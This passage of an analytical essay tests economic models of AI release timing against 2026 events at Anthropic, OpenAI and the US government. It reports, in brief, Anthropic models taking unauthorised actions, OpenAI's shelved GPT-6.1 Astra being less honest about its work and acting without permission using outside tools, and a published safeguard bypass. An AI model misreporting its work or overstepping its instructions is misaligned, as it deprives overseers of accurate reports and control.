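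Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, but its later actions are harder to reconcile with the prediction. In late July, it reported incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions. It then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

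On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies across the industry must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Altman also called for a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

A firm in the two-firm table would call for a joint slowdown while continuing to release, because it prefers joint delay but gains by releasing. Anthropic's earlier proposal for a pause had the same structure. Fudan University describes it as conditional on frontier labs in several countries stopping together, with effective verification. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam offers a less charitable explanation, that leading companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A company would publish the same essays under either explanation. The two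 differ over what it would do if its rivals slowed down, and nobody has yet seen that happen.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a voluntary agreement under which AI companies police themselves. Qi's model predicts that it will have no effect, but the accord is a poor test of the model because it concerns companies' internal controls and outside scrutiny and sets no release dates. The November releases therefore didn't break it. Among other steps, the accord encourages companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic has since begun doing so, but it had committed to that before the signing, so its decision can't be attributed to the accord.

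On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had already done on its own. It had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American labs are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

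Outsiders can't confirm the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw the original November date and won't see pretraining start. The best evidence is an investor document Anthropic filed on 26 October, which listed a delay of more than a month among the company's risks. A false statement there would expose the company to legal action, so the filing is more credible than an essay. The delay may slow Anthropic less than six weeks suggests, since smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's share price rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence about whether investors saw the delay as a loss.

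### The 168-day window and the real one

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview to about 50 partners through a programme called Project Glasswing rather than release it to the public. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The best window in *The Oracle's Gambit* for two flaws was 24 weeks, nearly three times that interval.

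By that game's success rates, a defender with Mythos Preview has about a 52 per cent chance of finding one flaw and shipping a patch within nine weeks, and a 99 per cent chance within 24. Nine weeks could still be a reasonable choice in the game, because with only one flaw the best window was 9 to 15 weeks in most draws, and a higher cost of delay would shorten it. Since nobody outside Anthropic knows what the delay cost, almost any window is consistent with the game.

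The real window is also hard to measure. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which Amodei says Anthropic first had models of this class in February. Even if partners had received access on 1 February, the window would have been about 18 weeks, about six weeks shorter than the game's answer.

The defenders' advantage may also have lasted beyond 9 June. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and earlier versions followed the same pattern. If Fable 5's safeguards worked, attackers got the model in June without its most dangerous abilities, and defenders kept an advantage. The game doesn't allow for this, because everyone with access to a model has the same success rates.

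On the other hand, Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, which the game would count as a leak. A 168-day wait from 7 April would have ended on 22 September, and waiting much longer would have protected defenders less and less because rivals were catching up. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

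The game was solved after Project Glasswing had begun and is presented as an interpretation of the programme, so its result can't count as a prediction that a lab would serve defenders first. A shortage of chips would also have led Anthropic to start with a few customers. Amodei says the company likely gave up a significant part of a several-month lead, but he acknowledges that critics could find an ulterior motive for each of its costly decisions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that those decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

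A week before the Mythos announcement, Qi posted a paper predicting that a firm with a large jump in capability should delay its release more than a firm with a small improvement. Anthropic then delayed Mythos, but its reason was that the model was too good at finding flaws, whereas Qi's stated reason is that the firm wants to maximise its advantage in quality. The prediction also doesn't follow from Qi's model, in which quality rises smoothly without jumps. Elsewhere in the paper, Qi argues that a clear frontrunner is under more pressure to release, so a quick launch of Mythos would have fitted the paper just as well.

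OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Qi predicts that a bigger first-mover advantage should shorten such limited stages, but greater concern about harm should make them more valuable. Both the advantage and the concern may have grown during 2026, so the spread of staged access is not a test of either prediction unless someone measures the two factors separately.

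### A government that acted in three days

Government teams in *Intelligence Rising* usually responded only after a product had caused trouble. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. Two days before the order, someone had published a technique that allegedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique revealed only minor, known flaws. The company couldn't apply the order to foreign nationals alone, so it disabled both models for all customers.

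Three days is much faster than the game allows, since a government in it may wait two years for its next turn. But the real government restricted access only after the model was on sale, 66 days after Anthropic had publicly described the danger. It had created a voluntary review scheme in the meantime. The wargame seems to have been right that governments react to products, but wrong about how quickly they can react.

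The government may have acted quickly because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Researchers would need to see how the government treats a company with which it has no dispute to tell whether it can generally act this quickly.

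None of the timing models includes a government that can take a model off the market after release. A developer that expected this would gain less from releasing first. In the two-firm table, releasing alone is worth 4 and joint delay is worth 3. Suppose a firm that releases alone has a chance *q* of losing access to its customers, which would reduce its payoff to 1. Releasing alone is then worth 4 − 3*q*, so a firm that expects its rival to delay will also delay if *q* is above one third. A government that acts only after release can therefore discourage the next early release if firms expect it to act again.

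### Why OpenAI shelved a finished model

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, 50 days after the news of the cancellation.

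A purely competitive model has trouble explaining this delay. It would predict a release, because OpenAI had a more capable product, close rivals and no legal obligation to wait. The delay also differs from play in *Intelligence Rising*, where no team delayed a finished top-level system over imminent safety concerns. But OpenAI had much less at stake than the teams in the wargame, for whom waiting could mean losing everything. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it lost only the extra sales that a better version would have brought in over seven weeks.

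An ordinary commercial reason might be enough to explain the decision. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, and companies in every industry delay faulty products. In Laufer and colleagues' game, customers pay for safety, so a developer could make the same decision without any concern for outsiders.

If the faults alone would not have cost OpenAI enough sales to justify the delay, some other payoff must explain it. Suppose the company expected a 5 per cent chance that the model would cause an incident serious enough to cut its $1.25 trillion valuation by 1 per cent. The expected loss is $625 million, which could exceed the profit from seven weeks of extra sales. Both percentages are invented, however, and a large enough assumed loss can explain any delay after the fact. The added payoff can be tested only if it also predicts something besides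 the delay.

| Added payoff | Why shelve the model? | What would support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | OpenAI might have to pay for damage by its agents | It delays less where contracts or laws limit what it owes |
| Reputation | An incident would alarm customers, investors or officials | It releases equally faulty models when public attention is low |
| Security | The model might endanger OpenAI's own systems | It restricts its own staff's use as well as sales |
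| Concern about harm | Staff don't want to hurt outsiders | It delays even when it expects no loss to itself |

The public record offers some support for two of these, security and reputation. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. A company worried only about customers would have had less reason to do so, so security probably mattered. Reputation is also plausible, because the decision followed months of reports about agents exceeding their instructions and became public the day before AI executives were due at the White House. Researchers inside the company had raised the concerns, which fits both sincere worry about harm and ordinary testing.

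Comparing cases could help show whether companies hold back models out of concern about harm or to avoid legal and commercial losses. Mythos mainly endangered outsiders whose software attackers might break into, while GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have affected its own users first. If a company holds back models like Mythos even when it forecasts no legal or commercial loss from releasing them, concern about harm becomes the better explanation. So far, though, the two cases come from different companies, so differences between the companies could explain the decisions.

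In Qi's game, making firms bear the full harm delays the first release, but it still comes well before the planner's date. Adding concern about harm to a preemption game would therefore slow a firm somewhat, but wouldn't make it cancel a release. Choi and colleagues' model is closer to this case, because a firm can test first and withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. To fit the case, the model would also need an option for the firm to sell an older model in the meantime.

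### What a proper test needs

The public usually learns when a company released a model, but not when the model was ready. Without that second date, a June release could mean that the company waited four months or that it launched as soon as the model was ready. Amodei's statement that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February is a rare exception, though it gives only the month and came from the company eight months later. A useful record would include when training ended, when the model passed each test, and what release date the company planned at the time.

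Researchers also need to know which delays staff requested and managers refused. Qi repeats anonymous accounts from late 2025 of employees who asked for more time and were refused because of competitive pressure. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the concerns of the company's own researchers prevailed. Refused requests seldom become public, while granted ones make headlines, so a count based on news reports can't show how often safety concerns prevail.

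The third requirement is a dated record of what each company expected its rivals to do. In preemption models, a company brings its release forward when it expects a rival to launch soon. A different model applies if the company reacts only after the rival launches, as OpenAI did in its Code Red. Suppose companies bring forward half of their planned releases when they expect a rival to launch within a month, and a fifth otherwise. Researchers would need about 39 releases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By mid-2025, according to Qi, the research group Epoch AI had counted just over 30 very large models from all developers.

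Even a complete list of releases would omit models that never leave the lab. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that some of their unreleased models might never reach the public. A study that counted only released models would miss the strongest cases of restraint and make companies look hastier than they are.

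Evaluators working inside the companies could collect these records. The research group METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, so such access is possible. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Companies would have to let evaluators publish the dates, perhaps after a year, when the dates would no longer help a competitor.

The next test of these models could come in January 2027, when Anthropic plans to start the delayed pretraining. The company says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. A purely competitive model predicts that it will start on time even if the security work is unfinished, especially if rivals have released new models in the meantime. A model in which the company puts enough weight on security predicts that it will wait until the work is done. If training starts on time, outsiders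 won't know which model was right unless an evaluator reports whether the work was finished.
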